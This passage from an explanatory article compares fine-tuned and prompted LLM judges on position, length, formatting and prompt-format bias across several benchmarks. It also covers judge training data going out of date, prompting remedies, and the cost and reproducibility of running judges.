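| Qwen3-8B | Prompted | 86.4 | 45.8 | 47 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Prompted | 85.6 | 30.0 | 60 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Prompted | 78.4 | 7.9 | 72 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Prompted | 79.6 | 9.6 | 72 |

Selene, which the company Atla fine-tuned from Llama-3.1-8B, has half the BSR of Qwen2.5-7B. But the two judges are right in both orders about equally often, because Qwen2.5-7B gives many more correct verdicts before the answers are swapped. Many of those verdicts result from the test's design, since a judge that favors the first answer looks accurate whenever the better answer comes first.

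The same design could make the fine-tuned judges look better than they are if they favor the second answer. The bandwagon pairs offer a rough check, because they come from the same collection and, judging by the scores, their order seems to be mixed. Before Zhou and colleagues add any claim about the majority, Qwen3-8B is right on 66.4% of these pairs, 20 points below its score when the better answer comes first. The difference is about 26 points for GPT-3.5 but only 0.6 to 2.8 points for JudgeLM, Auto-J and Selene, all in the same direction. These three judges therefore show little net preference for either position.

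JudgeLM-7B still changes many verdicts when the two answers are swapped. In about 16% of all the position pairs, its verdict went from right to wrong. On its own validation set, changes in both directions totaled 16%, so it was probably less consistent on unfamiliar questions and answers.

The two large prompted judges in the table, both from early 2025, are well ahead of all the fine-tuned ones. The same pattern holds on JudgeBench for a judge trained specifically against position bias. Xu and colleagues found that their 7B judge, trained with linked orders, was right in both orders on 56.86% of pairs. Prompted GPT-4o was lower, at 50.29%, but OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model from 2024, reached 83.71% with the same prompt. o1 was also less sensitive to order, without any training for it. Order can have changed its pick on at most the remaining 16.3% of pairs, while the trained judge changed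 its pick on 18.9%.

### Length and formatting bias

Fine-tuned judges compare less well with prompted judges on length and formatting. The table shows JudgeBiasBench results in percent and each model's release year. The overall BSR covers all 12 biases.

| Judge | Type | Year | Accuracy on original pairs | Length BSR | Formatting BSR | Overall BSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-J-13B | Fine-tuned | 2023 | 65.6 | 73.8 | 61.9 | 38.5 |
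| JudgeLM-7B | Fine-tuned | 2023 | 53.4 | 59.1 | 35.9 | 31.6 |
| Prometheus 2 7B | Fine-tuned | 2024 | 66.1 | 51.2 | 53.2 | 42.4 |
| Selene-8B | Fine-tuned | 2025 | 75.2 | 23.9 | 47.9 | 23.9 |
| GPT-3.5 | Prompted | 2023 | 69.1 | 66.0 | 41.1 | 35.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Prompted | 2024 | 71.8 | 36.2 | 42.2 | 26.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | Prompted | 2025 | 75.8 | 41.2 | 22.4 | 22.2 |
| Kimi K2 | Prompted | 2025 | 80.4 | 13.0 | 12.2 | 12.4 |
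| o4-mini | Prompted | 2025 | 83.8 | 30.5 | 13.7 | 12.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Prompted | 2025 | 83.4 | 22.5 | 17.6 | 11.8 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Prompted | 2025 | 83.9 | 11.2 | 22.1 | 10.2 |

Auto-J has one of the lowest position BSRs and the highest length BSR. It was trained on both orders of every pair, but nothing in its training countered GPT-4's preference for long answers, so both results are as one would expect. Selene is about as resistant to length bias as DeepSeek-R1 but loses nearly half of its correct verdicts when the wrong answer has better formatting. A judge's low BSR for one bias is therefore a poor predictor of its BSRs for the others.

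JudgeLM-7B is right on only 53.4% of the original pairs, barely better than chance. Its BSR is 31.6%, whereas choosing at random each time would give 50%, so its verdicts are fairly stable but have little to do with what people preferred. Some of the wrong verdicts may be ties, which JudgeLM can declare by giving equal scores.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the strongest prompted judge, also does worst on formatting, with a BSR of 22.1%, its highest on any of the 12 biases.

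Park and colleagues' EvalBiasBench, from 2024, gives a similar ranking. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Judge | Type | All biases | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| PandaLM-7B | Fine-tuned | 18.1 | 0.0 |
| Prometheus 2 8x7B | Fine-tuned | 33.8 | 14.7 |
| Auto-J-13B | Fine-tuned | 37.5 | 11.8 |
| LLaMA-3-8B with OffsetBias | Fine-tuned | 85.0 | 85.3 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | Prompted | 33.7 | 35.3 |
| LLaMA-2-70B | Prompted | 35.6 | 0.0 |
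| LLaMA-3-8B | Prompted | 51.2 | 23.5 |
| LLaMA-3-70B | Prompted | 75.0 | 61.8 |
| GPT-4o | Prompted | 86.9 | 91.2 |

The three older fine-tuned judges score below LLaMA-3-8B, which has had no judge training, but so does LLaMA-2-70B. Auto-J is a fine-tuned version of a smaller LLaMA 2 model, so its low score may reflect its starting model more than its judge training.

The 8B judge trained with OffsetBias gets 136 of the 160 verdicts right and GPT-4o gets 139, but they make different mistakes. When the user has forgotten to include a text, the trained judge gets 24 of 26 verdicts right and GPT-4o gets 13. GPT-4o does better when the user's text contains a question of its own, with 22 of 24 right compared with 12 for the trained judge.

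### Prompt-format bias

Prompt-format bias affects only fine-tuned judges, which can also be sensitive to parts of the prompt other than the reference. Xu and colleagues tested CompassJudger, a family of fine-tuned judges, on JudgeBench with their own prompt instead of the judges' usual one. Consistent accuracy rose by 3.14 points for the 7B judge but fell by 4.00 points at 14B and 4.57 at 32B. With 350 test pairs, each change is only 11 to 16 pairs, so some of the changes may be due to chance, but they are large enough to reorder judges that are a few points apart.

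Training a model to judge usually fixes format errors, as it did for JudgeLM, but some fine-tuned judges still make them. Xu and colleagues report systematic format problems for RM-R1-7B, which was right in both orders on only 16.29% of JudgeBench pairs, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

### The same model with and without training

To isolate the effect of training, the fine-tuned judge has to be compared with the model it started from. Five such comparisons are possible with published figures, all in percent:

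| Starting model | Judge training | Measure | Prompted | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral-8x7B | Prometheus 2 | EvalBiasBench accuracy | 33.7 | 33.8 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | Ordinary preference data | EvalBiasBench accuracy | 51.2 | 66.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Selene | BSR (lower is better) | 31.6 | 23.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Ordinary preference data | BSR (lower is better) | 26.9 | 20.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Linked orders | JudgeBench consistent accuracy | 38.9 | 52.3 |

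Training helped in four of the five cases. In both BSR comparisons, which cover all 12 biases, it removed about a quarter of the bias without using any pairs built for JudgeBiasBench. Bias-aware training then roughly halved the remaining bias for Qwen2.5-7B, but risked creating opposite biases. Zhou and colleagues suggest that current fine-tuning may encourage judges to rely on superficial features. Their figures don't support this as a general rule, because Selene and the Qwen judge are both less biased than the models they came from.

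Prometheus 2 is the exception. It has the same total as Mixtral on EvalBiasBench, but it did worse on length, with 5 of 34 verdicts right compared with Mixtral's 12. It did better when the user had forgotten to include a text, with 8 of 26 right compared with Mixtral's 1. Judge training can therefore reduce one bias and worsen another.

Fine-tuning can also reduce bias while harming judgment on hard questions. Selene agreed with RewardBench's labels 80.2% of the time, compared with 62.2% for prompted Llama-3.1-8B. On JudgeBench, Selene's consistent accuracy was no better than guessing, at 24.9% compared with 30.3% for the prompted model.

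Model size has a separate effect. When Zhou and colleagues applied their training to Qwen2.5 models from 0.5B to 14B parameters, the larger generative judges had noticeably lower BSR. With prompting alone, LLaMA-3-70B scored 75.0% on EvalBiasBench and LLaMA-3-8B scored 51.2%. That 23.8-point difference is larger than the 15 points the 8B model gained from ordinary judge training, but smaller than its gain with OffsetBias.

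The effect of reasoning is harder to isolate. Zhou and colleagues credit reasoning for the low BSRs of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini. But Kimi K2, a very large model that answers without a long reasoning stage, has almost the same overall BSR as o4-mini. Kimi K2 has a higher BSR than o4-mini on position (25.4% against 9.1%) but a much lower one on length (13.0% against 30.5%). Reasoning may help a judge decide close comparisons by their content, which would reduce position bias, without reducing its preference for long, detailed answers, but a comparison of two models from different companies is weak evidence for this.

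### New questions and newer answers

A judge's gains from fine-tuning may also shrink when its task changes. Huang, Qu and colleagues (2024) describe fine-tuned judges as task-specific classifiers in *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation*. Such a classifier learns to sort the kinds of pairs it has seen and won't necessarily sort other kinds well. In the title of the published version, they conclude that a fine-tuned judge is not a general substitute for GPT-4.

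JudgeLM-7B agreed with GPT-4 on 81% of its own validation pairs, but with people on 53% of the JudgeBiasBench originals. The two figures aren't strictly comparable because one uses GPT-4's labels and the other uses people's. But prompted Qwen2.5-7B, with no judge training, agreed with people on 72% of the same originals.

*On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* is a more controlled test of how judges handle change. Its main experiment uses olympiad-style maths questions, each paired with a right and a wrong answer from the same model. The answering models are split into an older, weaker group and a newer, stronger one. The newer group includes Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-3-12B and Llama-3.3-70B, so even the newer answers come from models released by early 2025. GPT-4o wrote the training judgments.

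The table shows consistent accuracy, in percent, on questions outside the training data. The judges were trained with supervised fine-tuning and DPO.

| Starting model | Prompted: older answers | Prompted: newer answers | Trained on older: older answers | Trained on older: newer answers | Trained on newer: newer answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 30.8 | 27.8 | 58.5 | 55.3 | 59.3 |
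| Ministral-8B | 33.8 | 29.1 | 56.7 | 53.3 | 60.9 |
| Mistral-24B | 40.8 | 38.0 | 71.4 | 65.2 | 71.1 |

The paper reports that judges trained on older answers get worse on newer ones, here by 3 to 6 points. But the untrained models also lose about 3 to 5 points, so newer models' mistakes may be harder to spot whatever the judge was trained on. Across all nine combinations of starting model and training method, the trained judge lost more than the untrained one in five cases and less in four.

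The last two columns give better evidence that training data goes out of date. Training on newer answers instead of older ones improved accuracy on newer answers in all nine combinations, by between 0.3 and 7.6 points. Judges trained on older answers were still much more accurate than the same models without fine-tuning, so an outdated fine-tuned judge was the better choice for a developer limited to models of this size.

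The paper recommends continuing to train an existing judge on newer answers, which takes less work than starting again. But in its table of raw scores for the DPO experiments that the main text relies on, judges trained from scratch on newer answers did about 4 points better on new questions than the updated judges, for all three starting models.

The judges' scores fell more on new questions than on newer answers. Judges trained on newer answers scored 6 to 10 points higher on fresh answers to their training questions than on answers to unfamiliar questions. They may have learned the correct results for the training questions, which would help them recognise a right answer without following its reasoning.

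These tests all stay within one collection of maths questions or, in a second experiment, one collection of multiple-choice questions. Moving from maths to chat is a bigger change, and Xu and colleagues' version of CompassJudger did worse there. The shelf-life experiments measure only consistent accuracy, not whether length or formatting bias grows as answers change.

### How far prompting reduces bias

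There are also remedies for bias in prompted judges. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) compares nine ways of prompting judges or combining their verdicts, across five general-purpose models from 2024 and 2025. It measures bias with pairs of answers that an unbiased judge should call a tie. The bias score is the share of pairs on which the judge prefers the answer with the suspected feature, minus the share on which it prefers the other answer. A judge that picks the formatted answer 80% of the time, the plain one 4% of the time and a tie otherwise would score +0.76.

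| Judge | Markdown over plain text | Longer over shorter |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 | +0.44 |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.04 |

Four of the five judges strongly preferred headings, lists and bold text to plain prose with the same content. People might also prefer formatting because it makes an answer easier to read, so Soumik asked two people to judge 30 of the pairs. They chose the formatted version 57% of the time on average, while the four judges chose it on 73% to 97% of those pairs. The gap is wide, although there were only two human annotators.

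The length scores come from 50 pairs in which Gemini 2.5 Flash padded an answer to nearly three times its length. With so few pairs, the small negative scores of Claude and GPT-4o could easily be due to chance, but the positive scores of the other three judges are too large to be explained that way. When the shorter answer was cut off partway, all five judges correctly preferred the longer one in most cases, so they could recognise when extra length was useful.

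These results seem to conflict with those of Norman and colleagues, who found almost no link between length and verdict on MT-Bench in models released up to March 2026. However, the two tests measure different things, because quality often decides the verdict in ordinary pairs, whereas the answers in Soumik's pairs differ in little but length. Newer models may also be less influenced by length.

Soumik calls position bias negligible, with scores of at most 0.04, based on a test that shows the judge two identical answers, which it can recognise as a tie. Different answers of similar quality are a harder test. When Soumik ran Claude Sonnet 4 on MT-Bench with the answers in both orders and counted conflicting verdicts as ties, 32.8% of its verdicts were ties. Some of those were ties in both orders, but the share of ties fell to 12.5% with a more detailed prompt, so many must have come from conflicting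 verdicts. Norman and colleagues' flip rates on MT-Bench, which reached 18.9%, are a better guide to position bias in early 2026.

The more detailed prompt asked the judge to reason step by step and to score five criteria. Combining this prompt with judging twice gave the best results on MT-Bench. The table shows percent agreement with the labels on 400 MT-Bench pairs and about 200 LLMBar pairs.

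| Judge | MT-Bench: plain prompt | MT-Bench: combined method | LLMBar: plain prompt | LLMBar: reasoning only | LLMBar: combined method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0 | 65.5 | 83.5 | 83.5 | 76.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5 | 71.0 | 80.0 | 83.0 | 81.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0 | 69.5 | 74.0 | 87.0 | 78.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.0 | 69.5 | 66.5 | 70.5 | 53.5 |
| GPT-4o | 65.0 | 65.7 | 73.4 | 76.4 | 65.3 |

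The combined method helped three judges on MT-Bench and hurt three on LLMBar. Ties explain much of the difference. People called some MT-Bench pairs ties, so a judge can be right to declare one. Every LLMBar pair has a winner, so turning conflicting verdicts into a tie is always wrong there. On its own, asking for reasoning never lowered agreement on LLMBar and raised Claude's by 13 points.

Prompts that improved agreement did not always reduce bias. The combined method raised Claude's agreement on MT-Bench by 11.5 points, but its formatting bias score also rose from +0.68 to +0.73. Reasoning alone lowered that score to +0.49, and lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's from +0.76 to +0.60, but both judges still preferred formatted text by a wide margin. No prompt reduced length bias in all five models. Soumik recommends removing formatting differences before the judge sees the answers. This works for both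 fine-tuned and prompted judges, though it would also remove a table the user had asked for.

Results for prompted judges depend heavily on how the test is set up. GPT-4o agreed with 73.4% of the LLMBar labels in Soumik's test, but with 84.0% of the verdicts in Park and colleagues' test on the full benchmark. The two tests used different samples and prompts, and may have treated ties differently. The 10.6-point gap is larger than many of the differences between fine-tuned and prompted judges, so a comparison is reliable only when the same researchers test both kinds of judge under the same rules.

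### Cost, reproducibility and privacy

Zhu and colleagues also give practical reasons for training a judge. A company can change or withdraw a hosted model, which makes old results impossible to reproduce, and sending test data to the company may expose that data. A developer with the weights of a fine-tuned judge can keep the judge unchanged and run it locally.

These advantages come from having the weights rather than from fine-tuning, since a developer can also download Llama 3.3 70B and prompt it locally. Fine-tuning helps by making a much smaller model usable as a judge, and small models take less compute to run. On eight GPUs, JudgeLM-33B judged 5,000 pairs in 15 minutes without giving reasons. The 7B version took 3 minutes without reasons and 50 with them, so most of its speed comes from leaving them out.

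The price advantage of fine-tuned judges has shrunk since 2023. Soumik estimates that Gemini 2.5 Flash with the combined method costs about $0.001 per comparison and Claude Sonnet 4 about $0.015, so 5,000 comparisons would cost about $5 with Flash or $75 with Sonnet. Zhu and colleagues spent $4,000 on GPT-4's training judgments, which excludes the cost of training and running JudgeLM. The same amount would pay for about four million comparisons with Flash. A fine-tuned judge is therefore most likely to save money when it supplies rewards for training other models, which can take millions of verdicts.

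A small judge needs less computation per run, so it can also judge each prompt several times. Xu and colleagues had their 7B judge write many judgments for each JudgeBench prompt and took the majority verdict. With about 30 judgments, it used as much computation as a single run of RM-R1-32B, a larger fine-tuned judge that writes long reasoning. Its consistent accuracy rose from 56.9% to 64.9%, compared with 54.3% for the larger judge. Prompted o1 was still almost 19 points ahead.
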